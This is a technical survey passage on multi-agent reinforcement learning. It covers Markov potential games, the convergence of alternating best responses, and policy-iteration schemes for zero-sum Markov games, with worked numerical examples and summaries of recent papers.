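Checking for a potential is easy in a one-shot game with a payoff table, but a two-state example from Leonardos and colleagues shows that a Markov game cannot be checked in the same way, one state at a time. State 0 always gives player 1 a reward of 2 and player 2 nothing, and state 1 does the reverse. In each state, both players choose 0 or 1. The game stays in the same state if their choices match and moves to the other state if they differ.

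The rewards do not depend on the actions, so any constant is a potential in each state. But player 1 wants the choices to match in state 0 and differ in state 1, and player 2 wants the opposite, so they are in effect playing matching pennies over the next state. With γ = 0.9 and play starting in state 1, player 2's best response keeps the game in state 1, which earns player 2 a discounted total of 20 and player 1 nothing. Player 1's response then moves the game to state 0 and keeps it there, which earns player 1 a total of 18 and player 2 only 2. Player 2's next response keeps the game in state 1 again, so the alternation never settles.

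The token game in which every run cycled is another case. In each state only one player has a choice, so that player's reward is a potential for that state, but the game as a whole has no deterministic equilibrium.

In both games the players disagree about which state they want to be in, but an exact potential can fail to exist even when they agree. In a second example from Leonardos and colleagues, two players with broadly common interests repeat a coordination game as long as both choose their first action, and otherwise move to a final state and stay there. Part of player 1's reward depends only on what player 2 does, and in a one-shot game player 1 could ignore it. In the repeated game, player 1's own policy affects how often it collects that part, so no single function matches both players' gains exactly.

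State-by-state potentials add up to a potential for the whole game if the actions do not affect the transitions. The other simple sufficient condition is that the players have identical rewards in every state. The fishery meets neither condition, because both populations affect next year's stock and their interests over fines conflict.

The state-by-state test can also reject a game that has a potential. Suppose the players' rewards in one state always add up to the same amount, so one player's gain is the other's loss. At the next step, each player receives the reward the other just had, multiplied by 1/γ to offset the discounting. Over the two steps, each player's discounted total is the sum of the two original rewards, so their interests no longer conflict.

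### Nash coordinate ascent

The climbing argument assumes exact best responses. Song, Mei and Bai (2022) adapted it in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* to players who do not know the model and must learn each response from play. Their algorithm, Nash coordinate ascent, is for games played in episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. It takes a tolerance ε as input and can start from any deterministic policies.

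1. Play the current policies for a number of episodes proportional to H²/ε², and average the returns to estimate each player's value.
2. For each player i, hold the other policies fixed and run a single-agent learning algorithm for a number of episodes roughly proportional to H³SAᵢ/ε², where S is the number of states and Aᵢ the number of player i's actions. The result is a new deterministic policy for that player.
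3. Play each new policy against the others' current ones, again for about H²/ε² episodes, and estimate how much the player gains.
4. If the largest estimated gain exceeds ε/2, adopt that player's new policy and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

The threshold of ε/2 allows for errors in either direction. Suppose each value estimate is within ε/8 of the truth and each learned policy is within ε/4 of a best response. An estimated gain above ε/2 then means a true gain of at least ε/4, so every adopted policy raises the potential by at least ε/4. If the potential lies between 0 and Φmax, the algorithm can adopt at most 4Φmax/ε policies, which is the bound that Song and colleagues prove. When the algorithm stops, each learned policy gains at most 3ε/4 and a best response gains at most ε/4 more, so no player can gain more than ε. With two populations, the Nash gap is the sum of both players' gains,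 so it is at most 2ε.

For two players and ten-step episodes, Φmax is at most 20, so a tolerance of 0.5 takes at most 160 rounds. The total number of episodes grows in proportion to Φmax·H³S(A₁ + A₂)/ε³ when ε is small, so halving ε multiplies the bound by eight. Two of the three factors of 1/ε come from learning a response, and the third comes from the number of rounds. Song and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of H²(A₁ + A₂)/ε² episodes to find a deterministic equilibrium, even with common payoffs. It is unclear from these two bounds whether the third factor of 1/ε is necessary.

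With two players and exact responses, choosing the player with the larger gain is the same as alternating after the first move, since the player that has just responded has nothing left to gain. The algorithm's stopping threshold is more useful for two populations, because without it learning errors could keep the policies changing indefinitely.

### Games that nearly have a potential

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, point out that there are few real-world examples of games that provably have an exact potential. They therefore measure how far a game is from having one. Their α is the smallest number for which some function Φ predicts every gain from a change by one player to within α:

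| [Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] − [Φ_s(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ_s(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] | ≤ α

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. Every finite Markov game is an α-potential game for some α, so the label is informative only if α is small compared with the payoffs. Any policies that maximise Φ from every state form a Nash equilibrium to within α.

The climbing argument still works if gains are measured from one fixed starting state and a population switches only when it gains more than α + δ. Each switch then raises Φ by more than δ. If Φ varies by at most C, there are at most C/δ switches, and once switching stops, neither population can gain more than α + δ by changing its policy.

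If the populations switch for smaller gains too, the run may cycle, but it still reaches an approximate equilibrium. Over a full cycle Φ returns to its starting value, so the movers' gains average at most α, and on at least one turn the mover gains at most α. The other population has just responded and can gain nothing, so the pair of policies before that turn is an equilibrium to within α. To find such a pair, one can record the mover's gain on each turn and keep the pair that preceded the smallest gain.

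α has a simple bound when the players are a team with slightly different preferences, each receiving a common reward plus a private term of size at most κ. Guo and colleagues prove that α is at most 2κ/(1 − γ)², but a more direct argument lowers the bound to 2κ/(1 − γ). The private terms change a player's total by at most κ/(1 − γ) under any policies, so they change the difference between two totals by at most twice that. For γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.01, the published bound is 2 and the direct one is 0.2. For comparison, a common reward between 0 and 1 adds up to at most 10 with this γ. The numerical estimates of α by Guo and colleagues also grew much more slowly with γ than their formula does.

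Another bound has been proved for congestion games, where players choose among shared resources such as roads. It falls as the number of players rises, because each player then has less influence on the next state. Two populations that each act as a single player do not benefit, because they count as only two players.

Guo and colleagues also propose the sequential maximum improvement algorithm, which needs less computation than full best responses. For every player and state, it computes the best choice for the current step, assuming that everyone follows the current policies afterwards. A small bonus for randomness makes this choice a mixture that favours the better actions. The algorithm then changes only one player's policy in one state, where the improvement is largest.

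The largest gain available to any player, averaged over T rounds, is guaranteed to be at most proportional to the square root or the fourth root of α + C/T, whichever is larger. If α is below 1, the bound after many rounds is proportional to the fourth root of α, so making α 10,000 times smaller reduces the bound only tenfold. Full best responses with a switching threshold have a much better guarantee, although each response takes more computation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be loose.

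In their experiments, the algorithm converged faster than a gradient method in an eight-player congestion game and more slowly in a sixteen-player voting game. They measured convergence by each run's distance from its own final policies, which shows that the runs settled but not that they settled at an equilibrium.

### A central agent and a population of local agents

*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) applies alternation to a central agent and a population of n identical local agents, such as a warehouse dispatcher and its robots. All agents share one reward, the sum of a central part and the average of the local parts. The central agent's state depends only on its own past states and actions. Each local agent's next state depends on its own state and action and on the central state, so local agents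 do not affect one another directly.

At each step the central agent sees the states of only k randomly chosen local agents, and each local agent sees only its own state and the central agent's. No agent can therefore follow a policy that depends on every agent's state, so Anand and Karmarkar look for an equilibrium among the policies that the agents can follow. The local agents all use the same policy, which reduces the problem to a two-player common-payoff game. If n local agents took turns separately, the known worst-case bound on the number of turns would grow exponentially with n.

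On the central agent's turn, the local policy stays fixed, and the central agent learns a response by value iteration in a simulated system with only k local agents. The local population's turn is harder because the central agent reacts to k sampled states, while a single local agent sees only two states and cannot predict the central agent's actions from them. Anand and Karmarkar therefore simulate k copies of the local agent, which choose their actions one after another within each step. A standard learning algorithm then finds a policy for this enlarged problem.

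After each turn, the algorithm compares the estimated values of the old and new policies. It rejects the new policy if its value is lower by more than 2η in any state, where η is an error margin. Otherwise, it accepts the new policy if its value is higher by more than 2η in at least one state, and stops if not. Anand and Karmarkar prove that, with high probability, the algorithm stops after a number of alternations proportional to √k, at a pair of policies from which neither side can gain more than 2η. Ignoring logarithmic factors, η shrinks like 1/√k.

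The constants in this guarantee are large. In the main experiment, 1,000 robots move among five zones while the dispatcher decides which zone gets priority, with γ = 0.95 and rewards of up to 14.5 per step. No policy can earn a total discounted reward above 14.5/0.05 = 290, but the formula for η gives a 2η of about 22,000 at k = 50, the largest sample Anand and Karmarkar tried. It would still be about 5,000 if the dispatcher saw all the robots. The theorem shows how the error shrinks as k grows, but it does not guarantee anything about this warehouse. Anand and Karmarkar say they designed the simulations to test the trade-off between reward and running time, not the constants.

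The simulations show that trade-off. Across 15 runs for each k, rewards generally rose with k and then levelled off, while running time increased. In one comparison, a dispatcher that observed 35 robots prioritised the most crowded zone more than twice as often as one that observed a single robot.

A second experiment placed 500 robots on a continuous line and represented both policies with neural networks. Rewards again rose with k, but the dispatcher's turn was not a true best response, because it was trained only to identify the most crowded part of the line. For both experiments, Anand and Karmarkar report rewards and the dispatcher's accuracy, but not how much either side could still gain by changing its policy. The results are therefore good evidence that alternation produces useful policies in this setting, but weaker evidence that these policies are near an equilibrium.

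### Dominance, contraction and complements

Alternation can also settle in games that have no potential, most simply because of dominance. If one of population 1's policies is best against everything population 2 might do, population 1 adopts it on its first turn, population 2 responds, and the procedure ends.

Alternation also settles under a weaker condition, which is checked by repeatedly deleting every policy that is not a best response to any of the other side's remaining policies. If this leaves one policy on each side, every run ends at that pair. The reason is that a policy played on turn t is a best response to one that was itself a best response, and so on back to the start, so the later a policy is played, the more rounds of deletion it is certain to survive.

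A game in which alternating best responses settle need not have a potential, as a variation on matching pennies shows. Each player has a third action that pays 2 whatever the other does, while heads and tails still pay 1 or −1 against each other. Both players choose the third action on their first turn. But when both are playing heads or tails, the loser can still improve by switching to the other side of the coin, and these improvements form a loop. No function can rise at every step of a loop, so the game has no potential, not even an ordinal one.

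Contraction applies when actions are quantities. Suppose the boats choose the share x of the fleet that fishes hard, the inspectors choose the share y that patrols, and the best responses are x = 0.8 − 0.5y and y = 0.2 + 0.6x. A change in x changes y by 0.6 times as much, which changes the next x by −0.3 times the original amount. The distance from equilibrium therefore shrinks by 70% each time both sides have moved. Starting from y = 0, the boats' share is 0.8, then 0.46, then 0.562, and it approaches the equilibrium value of 0.538. If the product of the two slopes were greater than 1 in absolute value, the distance would grow until a share reached 0 or 1.

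The contraction argument is of little use for games with finitely many actions. A contraction is continuous, but a deterministic best response stays the same as the opponent's probabilities change and then jumps to another action. It is continuous over all the opponent's mixed policies only if it never changes, which is the case of dominance again. Smoothing the responses restores continuity, but a fixed point of the smoothed responses is only an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

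In a game with strategic complements, each side's best response rises or stays the same when the other's policy rises. A fishing fleet and a group of fish processors choosing their capacity are a plausible example, since more boats make it worthwhile to build more plants, and vice versa. If both populations start at their lowest policies and break ties downwards, neither ever lowers its policy. With finitely many policies, the run must therefore stop, and it does so at the lowest equilibrium. A run that starts from the highest policies descends to the highest equilibrium.

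With one state and actions ordered from low to high, alternation also converges from every other start. If a population's second response is above its first, its later responses never fall, and if it is below, they never rise. With several states, one policy can be higher in the first state and lower in the second, which makes the two incomparable. Monotone responses alone do not prevent a run from switching back and forth between two such policies. But every run stays between the runs started from the lowest and highest policies, so if those two converge to the same point, every other run converges there too.

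Whether the procedure starts from the highest or the lowest policies can matter a great deal. If each population also earns more when the other's policy is higher, the highest equilibrium is the best one for both, so it makes sense to start from the highest policies. Compared with any other equilibrium, population 1 gains when population 2 moves up to its highest equilibrium policy, and population 1's best response then either raises its payoff further or leaves it unchanged.

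As with potentials, complements in each state's rewards do not guarantee complements in the whole game, because actions also affect the next state. In the two-state game with constant rewards, the rewards give neither player a reason to lower its action when the other raises its own, but both keep changing their actions in response to each other to influence the next state.

A game is weakly acyclic if an improving best-response path leads from every deterministic pair to an equilibrium. This is the broadest of these conditions, and every Markov potential game meets it, as does the extended matching pennies game. For two populations with unique best responses, it only restates that alternation always settles, so it doesn't explain why. In a small game, one can check the condition by computing the best response to every deterministic policy and looking for loops. Guo and colleagues describe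 the general problem of deciding whether a game is weakly acyclic as open.

### Slow runs

A potential guarantees that the run ends, but the run can be long. In one-shot games, it can take close to the general limit of about 2K turns even with common payoffs, where K is the number of deterministic policies on each side. For example, suppose each player has actions 1 to m, and both players earn 2i when both choose i, 2i + 1 when player 1 chooses i and player 2 chooses i + 1, and 0 otherwise. Starting from (1, 1), player 2 moves to 2, player 1 follows, and they continue this way until both reach m after 2(m − 1) turns.

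This staircase does not prove that a Markov game can take exponentially many turns, because the payoffs of policies that share most of their actions cannot vary as freely as the payoffs in the staircase do. But no general argument based on the potential alone rules out exponentially many turns.

Ignoring small gains avoids long runs, but it can produce a bad result. With m = 1,000 and payoffs rescaled so that the best is 1, each step of the staircase gains 0.0005. A procedure that ignores gains below 0.01 stops immediately at (1, 1), where both players earn 0.001. Neither player can gain more than 0.01 by deviating alone, so (1, 1) is an approximate equilibrium, but it is almost the worst one in the game.

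### Poor equilibria

Even when every best response is exact, alternation can settle on an equilibrium that pays both populations less than another would. Suppose a fleet and its fish buyers must each choose a harbour, and both earn the amount the table gives for their pair of choices.

| | Buyers at North | Buyers at South |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet at North | 10 | 0 |
| Fleet at South | 0 | 1 |

If the fleet moves first and the buyers start at South, the fleet goes to South and the run ends. Either side would earn 0 instead of 1 by moving to North alone, although both would earn 10 if they moved together. Replacing the 10 with a million would not change the outcome. Leonardos and colleagues prove that policy gradient, a small-step method, also reaches approximate equilibria in these games, but small-step methods are not guaranteed to reach the better harbour either.

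Changing the starting policy helps in this example. If the buyers start by choosing each harbour half the time, North is worth 5 to the fleet and South 0.5, so both sides settle on North. But if both sides lose 20 when the fleet goes to North and the buyers do not, the same starting policy makes North worth −5 to the fleet, which then chooses South. Running the procedure from many starts and keeping the best result is a reasonable precaution, but it does not guarantee the best equilibrium.

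When two populations have common payoffs, a known model and one authority in charge of both, optimizing both policies together is better than alternating. The authority can treat each pair of actions as a single action, which turns the game into a decision process with |A||B| actions in each state. The linear program for a single best response then finds the best pair of policies. That pair is also an equilibrium, since neither side can improve on the best joint result by changing its own policy. Alternation is useful when this is impossible, for example because there are so many players that their joint actions cannot be listed, or because the players, like the warehouse robots, cannot all observe the full state.

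If the two populations' payoffs differ, both may earn less at the equilibrium than they would at another outcome. Suppose two fleets each earn 3 if both hold back and 1 if both fish hard, while a fleet that fishes hard alone earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. The game has a potential, equal to 0 when both hold back, 2 when one fishes hard and 3 when both do. If both fleets start by holding back, alternation raises the potential to 2 and then to 3, but each fleet ends up earning 1 instead of 3. Restarting cannot help, because the game's only equilibrium is for both to fish hard.

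## Zero-sum games with a known model: which alternating schemes converge

In a zero-sum game, the two populations have no shared interest that could make alternating best responses converge. The procedure can cycle even in turn-based zero-sum games, where only one population has a choice in each state. Shapley's 1953 work shows that these games, unlike matching pennies, always have a deterministic equilibrium, so there is one the procedure could reach.

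Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, say that such failures are counterintuitive and have led to several incorrect convergence proofs. They cite Anne Condon's 1993 study of algorithms for turn-based games, among others.

### A cycle in a turn-based game

Suppose four states form a ring. Player 1 chooses in states 1 and 3, and player 2 in states 2 and 4. The player choosing can pass or push back. Passing gives both players a reward of 0, and it moves the game to the next state with probability ½ and otherwise ends it. Pushing back gives the player choosing a reward of −1 and the other player +1, and it moves the game to the previous state. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

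If both players always pass, neither loses anything. A player who pushed back would lose 1 and gain nothing, so this is an equilibrium with a value of 0.

Now suppose player 2 starts by pushing back in state 4 and passing in state 2. Player 1 collects 1 whenever the game is in state 4, and the game then moves to state 3, where player 1 can pass, which may return the game to state 4. Player 1's values satisfy V(4) = 1 + 0.9V(3) and V(3) = 0.45V(4), so V(4) = 1.68 and V(3) = 0.76. In state 1, pushing back gives player 1 a payoff of −1 but leads straight to state 4, so it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 1.68 = 0.51. Passing there is worth only 0.15, because the game would have to continue through three passes to reach state 4. Player 1's best response is therefore to push back in state 1 and pass in state 3.

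Player 2 now faces the same situation player 1 faced, one state further round the ring. Its best response is to push back in state 2 and pass in state 4. Player 1 then responds by pushing back only in state 3, and player 2 responds by pushing back only in state 4, the policy it started with. Two of player 2's four deterministic starting policies lead into this cycle, and the other two lead to the equilibrium.

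Each response exploits the other player's latest mistake as if that player will keep making it. Pushing back in state 1 makes sense for player 1 only while player 2 keeps paying in state 4, and player 2 stops paying the next time it updates its strategy.

### Hoffman–Karp: one side improves, the other responds

Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp published a scheme in 1966 that avoids this problem by having only population 2 play full best responses. For discounted games, it works as follows.

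1. Choose a policy σ for population 1.
2. Compute population 2's best response to σ, and let V(s) be what population 1 then earns from each state s. This is the value that σ guarantees, since no opponent can push population 1 lower.
3. In each state s, form a one-shot zero-sum game in which the actions a and b pay population 1 the amount M_s(a,b) = r₁(s,a,b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a,b) V(s′).
4. Solve each of these games by linear programming, and let population 1 adopt its optimal, possibly mixed, action in each state. Where its old action is already optimal, keep it.
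5. Return to step 2, and stop when V no longer changes.

In a turn-based game, step 4 is simpler. In each state where population 1 moves, it picks the action that maximizes reward plus discounted V.

In the ring, suppose player 1 starts by pushing back only in state 1. Player 2's best response is to push back only in state 2, which gives player 1 values of −1.68, −0.51, −0.34 and −0.76 in states 1 to 4. With these values, passing in state 1 is worth 0.45 × (−0.51) = −0.23, compared with −1.68 for pushing back. Passing is also better in state 3, at −0.34 compared with −1.46. Player 1 therefore passes everywhere, and player 2's best response is to do the same. The scheme reaches the equilibrium after one improvement.

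Plain alternation would instead have player 1 push back in state 3, to collect player 2's payment in state 2. That lowers player 1's guaranteed value in state 3 from −0.34 to −1.68. The Hoffman–Karp improvement avoids this because it does not assume that player 2's policy stays the same. It uses −0.51 as the value of state 2, which is what player 1's old policy guarantees there.

The guaranteed value never falls, in any state. To see this, let (T_σ u)(s) be the lowest payoff that population 2 can force in state s if population 1 plays σ for one step and the future is worth u. The guarantee V of the old policy satisfies T_σ V = V. The new policy σ′ maximises this lowest payoff in every state, so

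T_σ′ V ≥ T_σ V = V.

Raising u in any state cannot lower T_σ′ u, so repeatedly applying T_σ′ to both sides of V ≤ T_σ′ V gives V ≤ T_σ′ V ≤ T_σ′ T_σ′ V ≤ …. This sequence converges to the guarantee of σ′, which is therefore at least V.

If the guarantee does not change, then V equals the value of the one-shot game in every state. This is Shapley's condition for the value of the whole game, and only one V satisfies it. Shapley's value iteration replaces V(s) with the value of the one-shot game in every state at once, an operation written T*. The new guarantee is at least as high as one round of value iteration would make it, so each round multiplies the distance from the game's true value by at most γ.

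A turn-based game has finitely many deterministic policies, so the scheme ends at an exact equilibrium. With simultaneous moves, population 1's policies are mixed, and the scheme may approach the equilibrium without reaching it. Population 2's final best response then may not be an equilibrium policy. In matching pennies, for example, always playing heads is a best response to an even mix. To get an equilibrium pair, population 2 should take its policy from the one-shot games in step 4.

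### A cheaper scheme that can cycle

Hoffman–Karp requires a lot of computation because finding a full best response means solving a decision process in every round. In 1969, M. A. Pollatschek and B. Avi-Itzhak proposed a scheme that needs less computation per round because neither population responds to the other's whole policy. The scheme, now often called naive policy iteration, solves the one-shot game in every state and gives both populations their optimal actions. It then computes the value of this pair of policies from a set of linear equations and uses that value to form the next one-shot games.

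This saving removes the guarantee. The pair's value can lie above or below the true value of the game, so it no longer moves in one direction. This scheme also cycles on the ring. If only player 2 pushes back, in state 2, then in the next pair only player 1 pushes back, in state 3. The pushing back then moves to state 4, to state 1 and back to state 2.

Jan van der Wal showed in 1978 that the scheme can cycle. This can happen even in a game with a single state and simultaneous moves, such as the one below, where γ is ¾ and each cell gives player 1's payoff.

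| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, then continues | 6, then continues with probability 1/3 |
| Row 2 | 2, then continues | 1, then continues |

If the scheme starts with V = 0, the one-shot payoffs are 3 and 6 in row 1, and 2 and 1 in row 2. The solution is row 1 and column 1, and playing this pair forever is worth 3/(1 − ¾) = 12. With V = 12, the payoffs become 12 and 9 in row 1, and 11 and 10 in row 2. The solution is now row 2 and column 2, which is worth 1/(1 − ¾) = 4. With V = 4, the solution is row 1 and column 1 again, so V alternates between 12 and 4 and never reaches the true value of 8, which comes from row 1 and column 2.

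The scheme is a form of Newton's method, which searches for a zero of a function by following its slope at the current point. Here the function is the Bellman residual, T*V − V, the change that one round of value iteration would make to V. It is zero only at the true value. At V = 12, following the slope for row 2 and column 2 gives V = 4, but the solution of the one-shot game changes between V = 12 and V = 4, so the step overshoots.

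### The Filar–Tolwinski repair and its failure

Jerzy Filar and Boleslaw Tolwinski proposed a fix in 1991. Their algorithm computes the same step but may take only part of it. It tries the full step first, then smaller fractions, until the sum of the squared residuals over all states falls by enough. In the one-state game, the full step from 12 to 4 changes the residual from −2 to 2, so its square stays the same. Half the step leads to 8, the correct answer.

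Filar and Tolwinski stated a theorem that their algorithm always converges. Julien Pérolat and colleagues questioned the proof in 2016 because it assumes that the squared residual is smooth. Badger and colleagues then found a counterexample with three states and only one decision. In state 1, player 1 loses 0.71 and player 2 chooses where the game goes next. At every step forever after, player 1 loses ½ in state 2 or gains ½ in state 3. The discount factor is 0.6. Player 2 should choose state 2.

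If V starts at 0 everywhere, the two choices are tied. Suppose the algorithm picks state 3. The resulting policy is worth 0.04, −1.25 and 1.25 to player 1 in the three states, so the algorithm tries a step from V towards these values. Any such step makes state 2 the better choice for player 2 and increases the residual in state 1. If the algorithm takes a fraction α of the step, the sum of squares is about 1 + 0.12α + 1.13α². This is above its starting value of 1 for every positive α, so the search for a suitable fraction never ends.

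The failure depends on an unlucky choice at a tie. If the algorithm chooses state 2 at the start, it solves the problem in one step. The unrepaired scheme succeeds even after the unlucky choice, because it takes the full step and corrects player 2's choice in the next round. The example still disproves the theorem in substance. The theorem requires V to start at a particular constant, and Badger and colleagues give a similar example in which the algorithm fails from that start. They suspect that the algorithm could also get stuck from a start without a tie, by taking ever smaller steps towards a point where the squared residual has a kink, but they do not construct such a case.

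### Corrections that converge

Badger and colleagues propose residual conditioned policy iteration, which checks each step of the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak scheme before accepting it. Each round of the algorithm's simplest form, with exact arithmetic, works as follows.

1. Solve the one-shot games for the current V and compute the value U of the resulting pair of policies.
2. Compare the largest residual of U in any state with that of V.
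3. If the residual of U is at most γ times that of V, replace V with U. Otherwise discard U and apply one round of value iteration to V.

Value iteration multiplies the largest residual by at most γ, so every round does too, whichever branch it takes. The algorithm therefore cannot cycle, and it has the same worst-case bound on the number of rounds as value iteration. The residual also bounds how far the current policies are from equilibrium, so the algorithm can stop once the residual is small enough.

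In the one-state game, the algorithm accepts the first step, from 0 to 12, because the residual falls from 3 to 2. It rejects the next step, to 4, where the residual would still have size 2, and uses value iteration instead to move from 12 to 10. At 10, the two rows tie against column 2. If player 1 takes row 1, the next step leads to 8 and the run ends. If player 1 takes row 2, the algorithm rejects the step again and reaches 8 one round later.

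Another version tries to repair U instead of discarding it, by applying value iteration until its residual is small enough. A parameter m limits the number of repair attempts. Badger and colleagues tested m = 0 and unlimited m and found little difference in running time.

Another correction is *lookahead*, which applies value iteration several times before choosing each new pair of policies. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, prove that the errors then shrink exponentially. A simple bound shows why this helps. Suppose V is within e of the true value in every state, and the algorithm applies T* to it H − 1 times before solving the one-shot games. The value of the new pair is then within 2γᴴe/(1 − γ) of the true value. The division by 1 − γ accounts for the loss that can accumulate if both sides follow a bad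 pair forever, and a large enough H makes γᴴ small enough to offset it.

By this bound, seven extra applications are enough in any game at γ = ¾, and 28 are enough at γ = 0.9. The bound is conservative. In the one-state game, two extra applications bring V from 12 to 8.5. At V = 8.5, the one-shot solution is row 1 and column 2, and the value of that pair is exactly 8.

Lookahead requires the same amount of computation in every round, even when it isn't needed, while the residual check takes effect only when a step fails. Lookahead has an advantage in games with too many states to store a value for each, where a formula with adjustable parameters must represent the values. Winnicki and Srikant show that in games with a suitable linear structure, the computation lookahead requires depends on the number of parameters, not the number of states. They report that a correction by Dimitri Bertsekas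 (2021) also converges but requires storing much larger vectors, and that nobody appears to have extended it to games of this kind.

A third approach keeps the Hoffman–Karp structure but reduces the computation needed for the opponent's response. In *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games*, Ren, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replace the exact maximum over the opponent's actions with a smooth average that gives most weight to the most damaging ones. The error in one step is at most |ln w|/ρ, where w is the probability that the opponent's current policy gives to its best action and ρ controls the sharpness of the average. If w is 0.1 and ρ is 10, the bound is 0.23 per step, which can add up to 2.3 at γ = 0.9. The method therefore converges only approximately, and the approximation is poor if the opponent's policy gives its best action very little probability. In their tests on small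 games, the naive scheme diverged from some starting points and the smoothed one remained stable.

### Measured speed

The table gives Badger and colleagues' median running times in seconds. The small Markov games have 20 to 100 states and the large ones 200 to 1,000. In the inventory problems, the opponent is an imaginary adversary that chooses the transition probabilities within set limits.

| Method | Proved to converge | Small Markov games | Large Markov games | Large inventory problems |
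|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual conditioned, unlimited repairs | yes | 0.3 | 2.3 | 84.8 |
| Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | no | 0.3 | 2.3 | 87.2 |
| Filar–Tolwinski | no | 0.3 | 2.4 | 86.9 |
| Hoffman–Karp | yes | 0.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Lookahead | yes | 1.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Value iteration | yes | 3.4 | 253.0 | 23,629.6 |

The residual check adds almost no running time, since the corrected algorithm is as fast as the two schemes without a convergence guarantee. It is also useful in practice, because the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak scheme got stuck in a cycle on some of the inventory problems.

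The median speedups only partly support Badger and colleagues' description of their algorithm as several orders of magnitude faster than other convergent methods. On the large problems, it was about 110 times as fast as value iteration in Markov games and 280 times as fast in inventory problems, but only 6 times as fast in a grid-navigation problem and twice as fast in a gambling problem. On small Markov games, it was less than twice as fast as Hoffman–Karp. Hoffman–Karp would be a reasonable choice for a fishery model with a hundred states, and it is easier to understand and check.

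### How many rounds a turn-based game needs

For turn-based games, Hoffman–Karp is usually called strategy iteration. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, proved that with n states and m actions in total it takes at most

(m + 1)(1 + log_{1/γ}(n²/(1 − γ)))

rounds. At a fixed γ this is strongly polynomial. With 100 states, two actions in each and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 22,000 rounds. A player who controls half the states has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵.

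The proof shows that the scheme keeps eliminating actions permanently. In any round before the end, some action in the improving player's policy is especially bad when measured against the equilibrium values. Any later policy that used this action would be at least a certain distance from equilibrium. The policy's distance from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of γ or more per round, so after about log_{1/γ}(n²/(1 − γ)) rounds it is too close to equilibrium to use the action again. Each such block of rounds therefore eliminates at least one more of the m actions, so the scheme ends after at most m blocks.

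The bound grows as γ approaches 1, reaching about 276,000 rounds at γ = 0.99 for the same 100 states. Hansen and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Oliver Friedmann, that strategy iteration can take exponentially many rounds when γ is part of the input and can be extremely close to 1. They left open whether any other algorithm could solve such games in polynomial time.

The question is equivalent to a well-known one about simple stochastic games, which Condon introduced. In these games, two players and chance move a token around a graph. One player tries to bring the token to a target, and the other tries to prevent this. Auger, Badin de Montjoye and Strozecki (2021) reported in *A Generic Strategy Improvement Method for Simple Stochastic Games* that the best known deterministic algorithm took exponential time in the worst case, and that the best known randomised one took time exponential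 in the square root of the number of states that one player controls.

### What changed in 2026

Several results in 2026 lowered these bounds by treating the game's true value as the fixed point of T*, a map that never increases the largest difference between two guesses at that value. Any fast method for finding fixed points of such maps therefore also solves the game. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) credits Feodorov and Haslebacher with the first deterministic algorithm of this kind that takes less than exponential time.

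Two algorithms from October run in quasipolynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than polynomial time. One, from *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026), also uses the fixed-point approach. The other, by OpenAI, is for turn-based games scored by their average payoff per step and appears in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

Games without chance moves can now be solved in strongly polynomial time at any discount factor. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) proved this in November in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*. Their algorithm keeps a policy for each player and also computes full best responses, but unlike plain alternation, it doesn't adopt these responses as the new policies. It uses them only to bound the game's true value between the least that player 1's policy guarantees and the most that player 2's policy concedes. The algorithm then solves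 an auxiliary fixed-point problem centred halfway between the bounds, and changes an action only where this improves the player's guarantee. The largest gap between the bounds at least halves in every round, however close γ is to 1.

Lu and colleagues extend the result to games with chance moves, as long as the number k of states with such moves is fixed. The number of operations is then polynomial in the size of the game, but the degree of the polynomial can grow in proportion to 2ᵏ, so the method is practical only for very small k.

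A lemma in Lu and colleagues' proof may have much wider consequences. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an approximate fixed point of any map that never increases the largest coordinate difference between two points. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* had explained a month earlier that such an algorithm would settle the complexity of simple stochastic games. Together, the two results would make every turn-based zero-sum game solvable in polynomial time, with any number of chance moves and any γ, which would answer the question that Hansen and colleagues left open. Lu and colleagues do not state this conclusion, so for now it is an inference from their lemma. The same reasoning would give polynomial-time approximations for games with simultaneous moves, whose exact values can be irrational.

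## Responding to past opponents instead of the latest one

Alternating best response can cycle because each population treats the other's latest policy as permanent. The Hoffman–Karp scheme avoids this by planning for an opponent who will respond, but its reasoning applies only to zero-sum games. In 1951 George Brown proposed that each player play a best response to the average of everything the opponent has done so far, which requires no knowledge of the type of game. Ozdaglar and colleagues explain that Brown called this fictitious play because a single player could run it as a thought experiment.

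### Matching pennies round by round

In a one-shot game, each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, treats these frequencies as a mixed policy and plays a best response to it. In matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and player 2 wins 1 if they differ. Suppose both players start with heads and repeat their previous action when indifferent. The table groups consecutive rounds in which neither player changes its action, and the last column gives the Nash gap of the two average policies.

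| Rounds | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Player 1's heads and tails so far | Player 2's heads and tails so far | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2.00 |
| 2–3 | heads | tails | 3, 0 | 1, 2 | 1.33 |
| 4–7 | tails | tails | 3, 4 | 1, 6 | 0.86 |
| 8–13 | tails | heads | 3, 10 | 7, 6 | 0.62 |
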